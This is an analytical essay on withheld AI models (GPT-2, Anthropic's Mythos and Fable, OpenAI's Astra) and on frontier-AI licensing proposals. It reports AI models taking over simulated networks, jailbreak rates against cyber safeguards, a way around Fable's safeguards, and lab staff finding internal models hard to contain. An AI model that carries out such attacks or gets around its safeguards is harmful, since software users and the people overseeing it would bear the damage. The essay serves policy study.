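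In May 2019 OpenAI adopted what it called staged release for GPT-2. It published a version with 345 million parameters and shared two larger ones with selected partners in AI and security. In August it published the 774-million-parameter version but warned that misuse of that model, or a partner's findings, could still change its plan to release the largest version. It released the largest version on 5 November.

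In August 2019, before OpenAI released the full GPT-2, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy. They put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI's *GPT-2* (2019), the notice that accompanied the final release, acknowledged that larger language models had come out since August. The company said it had continued its staged release to give the field a complete example of one.

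OpenAI also reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. But its partners at Cornell found that people rated GPT-2's text as fairly credible, and its partners at a Middlebury Institute centre showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI concluded that both the staged release and the research partnerships were worth repeating.

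From August, anyone could download a model equivalent to GPT-2, and no known wave of machine-written fake news followed. GPT-2 therefore probably added little to what spammers and propagandists could already do. Without that equivalent model, nine months with no visible misuse would have proved little, because the restriction might have prevented it. Machine-written text did later become common in spam and political manipulation, after much better models had appeared, so OpenAI was more accurate about the direction of the technology than about the danger of this model.

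Withholding GPT-2 brought OpenAI a lot of publicity and set a precedent. In 2020 the company offered GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, only as a paid service under terms it set, and it never published the weights. It cited the control this gave it over misuse and its need for revenue.

### What Mythos Preview could do

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another had existed for 16 years in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video, in a line of code that automated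 tests had reached five million times. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to give an ordinary user complete control of a machine.

An attacker must find a flaw and then develop an exploit, a working way to take advantage of it. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview's skill at developing exploits was one of Anthropic's main reasons for limiting the model's release.

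Outsiders could check part of the case immediately, because maintainers had already repaired the three flaws that Anthropic described. For many other flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that will let it prove later what it knew in April without revealing the details in the meantime.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, also tested the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it completed 73 per cent of expert-level hacking exercises, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. The institute then tested it on a simulated company network, where a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the takeover in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

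That network was an easy target because nobody was defending it and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended businesses once someone gave it access to their networks, but said it couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

In 2019, OpenAI had imagined a misuse and shown some sample text. Anthropic could point to real flaws in software that billions of people rely on, and a government had confirmed much of the model's skill. But Anthropic's prediction of severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security if such models spread was still conjecture. How severe they would be depends on how many attackers want to cause havoc and how fast defenders repair their systems, and testing the model can't measure either.

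### Who received access

Anthropic named eleven partners at the launch: the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple, Nvidia, Cisco, Broadcom and Amazon (through its cloud division), the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (words or parts of words) of input and $125 per million of output. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised to report publicly within 90 days.

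Most of the world's software companies did not get access to the model. A small firm benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows, but it couldn't use the model to examine its own code. Attackers also target small firms. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reports that at least one in five cyber incidents the year before had targeted a company with fewer than 1,000 employees. Maintainers of open-source projects could apply for access, but most independent researchers could not check the findings Anthropic had not yet disclosed. The launch list included no governments, although Anthropic was discussing the model with US officials and had let the British institute test it.

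Some people without access accepted the decision. Simon Willison (2026), an independent developer, thought it was reasonable to give the software industry time to prepare.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) reported that the project's first partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws. The company was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. These were a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers that Anthropic estimated would probably need the most advanced tools. The company said it couldn't sell the model to all of them because no developer yet had safeguards strong enough to stop misuse.

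### The US government takes a hand

Project Glasswing began as a private arrangement, and within weeks the White House was trying to control who could join. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that officials had asked Anthropic not to widen access. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, Anthropic had wanted to expand access from roughly 50 companies to 120. Officials cited security and also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both the government and more customers. Anthropic denied that it lacked the computing power.

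No law allowed the White House to forbid the expansion. Anthropic could have gone ahead, but that would have damaged its relationship with the administration. Dean Ball, a former administration adviser, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

A year earlier, officials in the same administration had dismissed such warnings as self-serving. David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, had complained of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". Now the administration wanted to restrict access to Anthropic's model more tightly than Anthropic did. It had no wish to help the company, which it was also trying to designate a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military use of its models. That makes it hard to explain the whole episode as marketing that fooled the government. But the officials also had their own interest in restricting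 access. The National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence service, was using Mythos Preview to look for flaws in Microsoft's products, and keeping such a tool from others gives the agency an advantage.

In June Anthropic released two more models. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners, while the public got Claude Fable 5, a version with safeguards meant to block dangerous requests. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic could comply only by switching the models off for everyone.

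Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed officials had learned of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, which revealed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. It objected to recalling a model available to hundreds of millions of people. But it supported a legal power to block unsafe releases, as did its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that month. Without such a law, Anthropic had no published standard to meet and no clear process for contesting the order.

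A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) thought Anthropic had brought this on itself, because its warnings had given the government its legal case. The criticism has some merit, since a company that describes its model as a danger to national security can't expect to remain the only judge of who uses it.

The government relented in stages. GovConWire reports that Mythos 5 returned first to a limited group of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. According to MeriTalk, Anthropic had by then agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more closely with the government. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. In under three months, restricting access to a new model had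 gone from a single company's decision to something close to common practice among American frontier AI companies.

### Attempts to reproduce the findings

Withholding Mythos Preview would protect nobody if cheap, freely available models could do the same work. The best-known attempt to show that they can came from AISLE, a start-up that uses AI to find and repair software flaws. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, took flaws described in Anthropic's announcement and gave small models just the relevant code. All eight models tested spotted a serious flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, including the smallest, which cost 11 cents per million tokens.

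The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One small open-weight model worked out essentially the whole problem, while another classified the code as robust. Fort concludes that skill in this field is "jagged", meaning that models rank differently from task to task, and that the system of checks experts build around a model matters more than the model itself.

However, the models in the experiment didn't have to search for the flaw. A large program has hundreds of thousands of files, and AISLE had already picked out the right few lines. Fort says the tests don't show that open models can find and exploit such a flaw on their own. Two days after publication, prompted by an outside reader, he added a test in which six models examined the FreeBSD code after its repair. Three wrongly reported a flaw in every run, and only one was right in all three runs.

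False alarms of this sort create a lot of work. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and ten contain a serious flaw. A model that flags all ten but also flags a fifth of the sound functions produces about 2,000 warnings, and someone has to check them all to find the ten real ones.

AISLE's record is better evidence for Fort's view than his experiment is. The company had been running its system, which uses a mixture of models, since mid-2025, and it counts more than 180 externally confirmed flaws in over 30 projects. But AISLE also sells an alternative to Mythos, so it had a commercial reason to play the model down, as Anthropic had to play it up. The Decoder compared AISLE's report with another attempt at reproduction and noted that neither rules out that Mythos was better at building working exploits.

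Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). For exploits, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 large organisations, newly recorded serious flaws were at 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But Anthropic had just given out up to $100 million of free usage, and older models might also have found many of those flaws if someone had paid to run them on the same scale.

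The case of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, avoids this difficulty because its maintainers had already had AI tools check the code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting flaws, but that its advance in finding them is uncertain and its main benefit there may have been fewer false alarms. That supports a narrower restriction than the one Anthropic chose, because defenders mostly need to find and repair flaws, while attackers need exploits.

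### How long the lead lasted

On some measures Anthropic's lead lasted only weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month, and The Decoder reports that it scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on isolated expert tasks in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. Sceptics then asked why the release of GPT-5.5 had caused no disaster. Part of the answer is that early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview. A newer version was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated networks. By Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend, and the version of Mythos Preview that partners received was about seven months ahead.

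Open-weight models matter more for this question because their developers can't monitor users or withdraw access. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The institute described the gap as time for defenders to prepare, but warned that the estimate might not hold for the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made.

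The next result seemed to support that caution. The American and British institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) included a test of the model's ability to build exploits for known flaws. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models.

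The delay was short. Moonshot published the weights of a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November. On 8 December the AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the model matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the earlier ones. The model never refused a task, so the institute did not have to bypass any safeguards. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) put the cost of a successful attack at about $42.

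A model of this class was free for anyone to download about seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and about five months after Mythos 5. In June Anthropic had expected many other companies to have such models within six to twelve months, and to be able to release them without safeguards. If anything, that forecast was slightly slow. GPT-2 had been copied in about six months, so the delay was roughly the same for a far larger and more expensive model.

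Anthropic had meanwhile widened access to its own models. On 6 October it opened an expanded verification programme with three levels, to which security teams could apply. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which describes the latest model in the series, gives a starting price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Glasswing partners were to pay. The general public can use Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with safeguards for dangerous subjects. Anthropic had moved from withholding a whole model to withholding some of its abilities, which now makes little difference to most users but still matters a lot to security researchers whom Anthropic turns down.

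### A head start and an exclusive

Withholding a model helps defenders when it gives them time to repair flaws before attackers can find them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that partners know of 10,000 flaws and repair 1,000 a month. If attackers get an equally good model after seven months, 3,000 flaws are still open. If the model had been released to everyone on the first day, attackers could have looked for all 10,000. If partners repaired 2,000 a month, they would finish in five months, and a longer delay would not help with those flaws.

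The speed of repair therefore matters as much as the length of the delay. Anthropic acknowledged in June that checking, reporting and repairing flaws had become the bottleneck. A repair also protects only the people who install it, and hospitals and small businesses are often slow to do so. No public count shows how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had repaired by the time Moonshot published its weights, so it is impossible to say how much the delay helped.

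The same head start gives whoever holds the model an exclusive privilege. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper as saying that a private company now had powerful exploits for almost every well-known software project. Anthropic promised to use them for defence, but customers and voters could not enforce the promise. Platformer adds that concentrating such abilities in one company makes its model more attractive to steal.

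The arrangement also had commercial advantages. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security to other businesses, and early access to the best tool let them offer something smaller rivals couldn't match. Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done the equivalent of a year's security testing in under three weeks. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were both partners and the cloud companies through which other participants could reach the model. Anthropic gained valuable customers and a reputation for having the most powerful model in the world.

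None of this shows that Anthropic acted in bad faith. General release would have brought in far more paying users, and a company that only wanted attention could have got it while giving up less revenue. The privilege arises whatever the motive, because defenders can't have a head start unless others are denied access. Anthropic could make the group of defenders larger and choose it more openly. It suggested at the launch that an independent body might eventually run such work, so that a company that profits from the choice of beneficiaries would no longer make it. At the end of 2026 Anthropic still ran the verification programme itself.

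### Models and discoveries kept inside

OpenAI released its next-generation model, GPT-6 Astra, to the public in 2026, relying on safeguards instead of limiting access to a closed list of users. It did so although Astra was the first of its models that it rated "Critical" for cyber capability in a safety report. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, a large improvement on the 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, though a determined attacker can try more than once.

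On 1 December the British AI Security Institute reported on tests of the model with those safeguards switched off. According to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both Astra models took over the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, without human help. The institute had strengthened the network's security and had not deliberately planted a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Again nobody was defending the network, and an error in the set-up had given the models a head start.

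Even allowing for that, AI had gone in eight months from sometimes beating a weakly defended network to always beating a hardened one. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, anyone will be able to download a model with Astra's abilities in the first half of 2027. Astra's public release behind safeguards doesn't prevent that, and withholding it altogether wouldn't either.

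Four days later, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that unreleased models at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had informed the US government first, and they withheld both the algorithms and the methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public and said that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. Both companies brought forward their own move to those standards to the first half of 2027.

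Outsiders can't examine this evidence as they could a repaired flaw in OpenBSD, but they don't have to rely only on the companies' word. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and affected algorithms in use, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Secrecy is easier to defend here than it was for GPT-2. A maintainer can repair one program in days, but replacing a cryptographic algorithm means changing every system that depends on it, which can take years. In the meantime, two companies and a few governments know about weaknesses that most owners of the affected systems are unaware of. Two laboratories found these weaknesses independently, which suggests that a third will too, so they may not stay secret for long.

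Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (24 November 2026) that many employees at both companies no longer believed their employers could safely release their strongest internal models. Those models were far more powerful than the public ones, and the companies had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought training should stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model internal did not make it safe.

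Anthropic's reply is right about loss of control, because withholding a model can't prevent that while the developer is still running it. An internal-only policy would also deny outsiders the benefit that Project Glasswing offered. The developer could keep using its best model to write software and build its successor, while customers, defenders and independent testers fell further behind.

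## Licensing frontier developers: the 2023 proposal and its return in 2026

Anthropic chose to withhold Claude Mythos Preview, but another company with an equally capable model could have put it on sale. Licensing would let a regulator block such a sale. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Congress for a licensing agency in 2023. Congress didn't create one, and by 2025 Altman was warning against rules that would slow his company down. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind each proposed mandatory testing of frontier models, and the dispute about who would benefit started again.

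### The spring of 2023

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories, who included Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. A pause would have held back the leading companies while their rivals caught up. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, and no leading laboratory paused.

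On 16 May Altman proposed a different remedy to a Senate subcommittee, an American or global agency that would license the most powerful systems and could, as the news outlet Cheddar quotes him, "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards". SiliconANGLE (2023) reports that he also wanted developers to test models internally and externally before release and publish the results. The law firm Pillsbury lists Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among the senators who supported a federal AI agency. In Tech Policy Press' transcript, *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing on Oversight of AI*, Durbin says he can't recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them".

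Support for an agency also came from outside the companies that might profit from one. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, said at the same hearing that the United States probably needed a cabinet-level organisation for AI. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, preferred to regulate AI at the point where people use it.

There was little evidence of danger. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, described more than six months of tests on GPT-4, including one by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, of whether the model could act autonomously. OpenAI had reported in March that GPT-4 was ineffective at copying itself and gathering resources without help. So in the most relevant test then available, the current model had lacked an ability central to fears of losing control. Altman was asking for licensing because of what later models might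 do. His proposed requirements also resembled what OpenAI already did, so the company would have had to change little, while a newcomer would have had to build a testing programme from scratch.

Altman told the senators that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that countries aren't diverting material into weapons, was a precedent for global rules on AI. He thought such rules were workable because few companies make the necessary chips and the United States has power over those companies. Six days later he and two colleagues at OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence*, which proposed an international authority to inspect the most powerful AI projects, audit them and restrict how developers deploy their models. They wanted to exempt companies and open-source projects below a high threshold from licences and audits. The nuclear comparison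 works fairly well for chips, which inspectors can count, but badly for trained models, because a thief can copy a model's file and leave the original intact.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field. The statement recommended no policy, so people who wanted a licence, a halt or just more research could all sign. It showed that many experts took the risk of extinction seriously, but not that they agreed with Altman's proposal.

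### How a licence would work

*Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023), by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, set out the idea in detail. Some of its two dozen contributors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and others at universities and research institutes. They gave three reasons why ordinary product rules might fail. Dangerous abilities can emerge unexpectedly, so a developer may not discover them until after release. Nobody knows how to guarantee that a released model won't cause harm, because users find ways around its safeguards. Models can also spread quickly if developers publish them, competitors reproduce them or thieves steal them.

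Under a licensing system of the kind the paper considers, a developer would go through roughly these steps:

1. The regulator decides which models need a licence. Nobody can test a model before it exists, so the regulator would probably start from the computing power used in training.
2. The developer registers a large training run in advance and describes its plans and security. If the licence covers training as well as release, the developer needs permission at this point.
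3. The developer tests the trained model for dangerous abilities and for how reliably people can control it.
4. Outside experts check those tests and run their own.
5. Standard rules match the level of risk to a form of release, which might be general access, access with safeguards, access for vetted users or none.
6. After release the developer watches for new dangers and repeats the assessment when it learns of them. The regulator can impose fines or withdraw the licence.

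Requiring a licence to train a model would protect against more than requiring one to release it, because thieves can steal an unreleased model and a model might escape control inside the laboratory. But the regulator would have to judge a model that didn't yet exist, and a mistaken refusal would prevent the research as well as the product. Anderljung and colleagues presented licensing as one of several options, along with self-regulation and a supervisory authority able to punish violations. They thought licensing might be warranted only for the riskiest activities, where other approaches looked inadequate, and acknowledged the danger of regulatory capture.

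### Four critics

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, responded within days with *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, cannot be made safe for every possible use, and that governments should therefore regulate uses, as IBM had also suggested. He feared that under licensing a few companies would keep the full models for themselves and give everyone else restricted versions, which would increase the companies' advantage.

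Rules on use work well for a hospital or a bank, which a regulator can identify and fine. They do much less to stop a criminal who has downloaded a model, and they don't apply to a system that escapes control before anyone sells it. Howard's worry about power is harder to answer, because by late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far stronger than their public ones. That happened without a licensing law, but a licence that covered only release would allow it to continue.

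Narayanan and Kapoor made a more practical objection in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). The cost of training a model with any given ability keeps falling, so a regulator trying to contain that ability would have to police ever smaller developers all over the world. They also warned that if thousands of products ran on a few licensed models, one flaw could affect all of them.

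Supporters of licensing can concede most of this, because a delay has some value even if the ability eventually spreads. Attackers had to wait about seven months for an open-weight model in the class of Mythos Preview, and defenders could repair software in the meantime. A delay is much less useful against dangers that nobody can fix in a few months. Licensing could worsen the shared-flaw problem, but that problem already exists because most AI products run on models from a few companies.

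Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, attacked the motives behind the campaign. He told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source AI, and were spreading fear of extinction to win rules that would damage it. Hinton replied that he had left Google to speak freely about the danger. Ng's account doesn't explain the positions of Hinton or Bengio, neither of whom had a frontier company to protect. It may explain some of the corporate support, but commercial interest affected both sides. Meta and IBM, also large companies, launched an alliance to promote open AI that December. Companies that sold access to closed models tended to be more comfortable with licences than companies whose strategy depended on open ones.

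In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) sees the talk of catastrophe as a way to avoid regulation. He compares AI companies with the tobacco industry, which fought regulation by demanding more research into harms already documented. He argues that AI companies moved attention to harms that had not happened. In 2023 European politicians were negotiating the AI Act, which dealt with problems such as discrimination. That September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement and then praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Kayser-Bril doubts that executives planned this together and thinks it more likely that they saw the story worked.

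OpenAI's conduct gives this argument some support. *Time* reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act, then under negotiation, while asking Congress to create a new agency. But the final AI Act, adopted in 2024, included duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models that the Commission's 2021 draft had lacked. If the companies hoped that talk of extinction would spare them regulation in Europe, it did not spare them these duties.

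### A cost that doesn't shrink with the company

Critics can argue that licensing favours large companies without proving bad motives, because a fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. Suppose a licence requires lawyers, security staff and outside tests costing $5 million a year. That is 0.05 per cent of revenue for a company with $10 billion a year, but 25 per cent for one with $20 million, which might be more than the smaller company's entire profit. The small company would have to raise its prices, find a richer partner or leave the market. If it left, the large company would gain customers. A large company could therefore support the rule sincerely and still gain from it after paying the full cost.

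Waiting for a regulator to examine a new model also hurts small companies more, because a start-up with one product has no other income, while a company with many products can rely on income from its others.

A legislature can weaken the effect by exempting small companies, paying for the tests itself or charging fees in proportion to revenue. The effect is also weaker at the frontier than the example suggests, because a $5 million fee would add only 1 per cent to the costs of a developer that spends $500 million training a model. The fee would most threaten companies that could never have built a frontier model but fall under the law because its drafters set the threshold too low.

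### What other rules have done to competition

No country had a licensing system for frontier AI that economists could study, so the best evidence on whether regulation entrenches large companies comes from other laws. Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers used by more than 27,000 websites. A week after the law took effect, the websites were using 15 per cent fewer suppliers for European visitors, and were more likely to have dropped small ones. Concentration among suppliers rose by 17 per cent, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. The overall effect had faded by the end of the year, but it persisted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely.

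Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) found a larger effect in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the law caused about a third of available apps to leave and halved the number of new ones.

These studies make the fixed-cost argument plausible, but they don't show what an AI licence would do. GDPR applies to businesses of almost any size, whereas a frontier licence might cover fewer than ten. Websites may also have dropped small suppliers because they feared liability for the mistakes of companies they didn't know, which is unrelated to those companies' own costs. Nor was GDPR a clear case of regulatory capture, since Google and Facebook gained market share from a law that the technology industry had lobbied hard to soften. A company's opposition to a law therefore isn't proof that the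 law will hurt it.

Wei and colleagues' interviews with 17 AI policy experts concern company influence more directly. Fifteen of the experts described companies setting the agenda, 13 described advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic research and nine mentioned control of the information that reaches officials. These counts don't measure how often companies succeeded or whether the public was harmed as a result, and the experts had no American licensing system to observe. But the interviews do suggest that a licensing agency would be vulnerable because it would depend on companies for knowledge of their models. Its officials could come to see the risks as the companies do, even if nobody offered them favours.

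### Concentration without a licence

A licence does less harm to competition if there would have been little competition without it. Some scholars think AI is a natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two. Railways are the classic example, because a second track between the same towns is mostly waste. AI looks similar because training a model is expensive but answering one more question is cheap. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman add that popular models collect more data from users, improve faster and so become even more popular.

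Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reject both arguments. They argue that training costs are large but modest relative to the market, which has room for several companies. They suppose that OpenAI spent about $1 billion training GPT-5 and perhaps $5 billion a year answering users, against expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. They also think user data matters less than it did, because developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained on problems with checkable answers. Newcomers have also succeeded before. OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google, even though Google invented the design behind today's language models in 2017 and had far more money and computers than anyone else in the field.

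Goldstein and Salib mainly argue that imitators keep leaders from charging monopoly prices for long. GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train. The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained a better model, V3, for just over $5 million, not counting research. They attribute such savings to two facts: the cost of training a model to a given standard halves about every eight months, and a model only slightly worse than the best needs far less computing power.

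Their claim that matching the best model is cheap after six months seems too optimistic given their own figures. If costs halve every eight months, a $1 billion training run would still cost about $600 million six months later and $125 million after two years. DeepSeek released its V3 model 21 months after GPT-4. Some imitators may save more through distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. In *A FINRA for AI?*, Kahn (2026) reports speculation that Moonshot did this with American models to build Kimi K3.

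Even Goldstein and Salib count only about four companies at the frontier, and that is without a licensing requirement. They also leave aside the market for chips, which they consider substantially more concentrated. A frontier licence would therefore probably harm competition mostly by holding back the imitators. Even with an honest and competent regulator, this creates a trade-off. If the law exempts imitators, prices should keep falling but dangerous abilities will still spread after a delay, whereas covering them contains those abilities better but removes the main check on the leaders' market power.

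### The proposals of 2026

Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025 and asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", as Fortune (2025) reported. This change is hard to explain if he had wanted a licence to keep out rivals, since OpenAI faced more of them by then, or if he had been sincerely alarmed, since the models had become more powerful. Washington had turned against AI regulation, which may explain the change better than either motive.

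State legislatures were more active, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that by June 2026 their strictest proposals had failed, while modest laws that mirrored existing industry practice had passed. The leading companies can easily obey such laws because they already do most of what the laws require.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei explained why Anthropic had so far asked mainly for transparency. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, and he had feared that a detailed law would impose pointless duties while missing the real risks. He thought Mythos Preview had ended that uncertainty, and wrote, "However, now the risks are clearly here." That is convincing for cyberattacks, because outsiders had confirmed real flaws and a government had tested the model. But he said only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious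 risks from autonomous AI might not be far behind. His proposal covered all three risks, so it still relied partly on dangers that nobody had seen.

He compared frontier models to aircraft, which can't carry passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration certifies them. Qualified outsiders would test each model for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable.

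Anthropic (2026) published a more cautious legislative framework alongside the essay. It leaves open how an agency would stop a release and says lawmakers could begin with a lighter approach. One option would let the agency act only by suing the developer. Another would bar it from acting on its own view of the risk, limiting it to grounds such as a skipped test or an assessment that found a significant danger. Such limits would have mattered that month, when officials forced Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

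OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published eight days before Anthropic's framework, would also require tests before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would run the tests but could only recommend changes. In July Hassabis published a third plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that American brokerage firms fund and a federal agency oversees.

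| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent evaluators, perhaps later a government agency | CAISI | A new standards body, funded mostly by industry |
| When tests become compulsory | Within six months of the law | Once CAISI has the staff and expertise | After a voluntary period, once the tests work well |
| Power to stop a release | Yes, with several options for limiting it | No | Yes, once tests are compulsory, for the US market |
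| Who is covered | Developers above thresholds for computing power and for revenue or research spending | The most capable models, with no figure given | Models above set scores on regularly updated tests |

OpenAI's version isn't really a licence. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that a developer could release a model against CAISI's advice, or without it if CAISI missed its deadline. The rule would therefore be weakest when CAISI had too much work to finish its reviews on time. Publicity and the threat of lawsuits would still put pressure on the developer, but they couldn't reverse a catastrophe after a release.

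Khan is equally doubtful of OpenAI's promise that the plan would protect competition. She describes the tests and audits as a "tollbooth" that a start-up reaches just as it tries to become a frontier developer. The harm depends on the threshold and on who pays, and OpenAI specifies neither. She also thinks whoever designs the tests will decide what the law means in practice. CAISI would work with the companies, using data they supplied, to develop its measure of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up its own development. Since there are only about five frontier developers, Khan suggests that government staff could do all the assessments themselves, which might be quicker and harder for the industry to influence.

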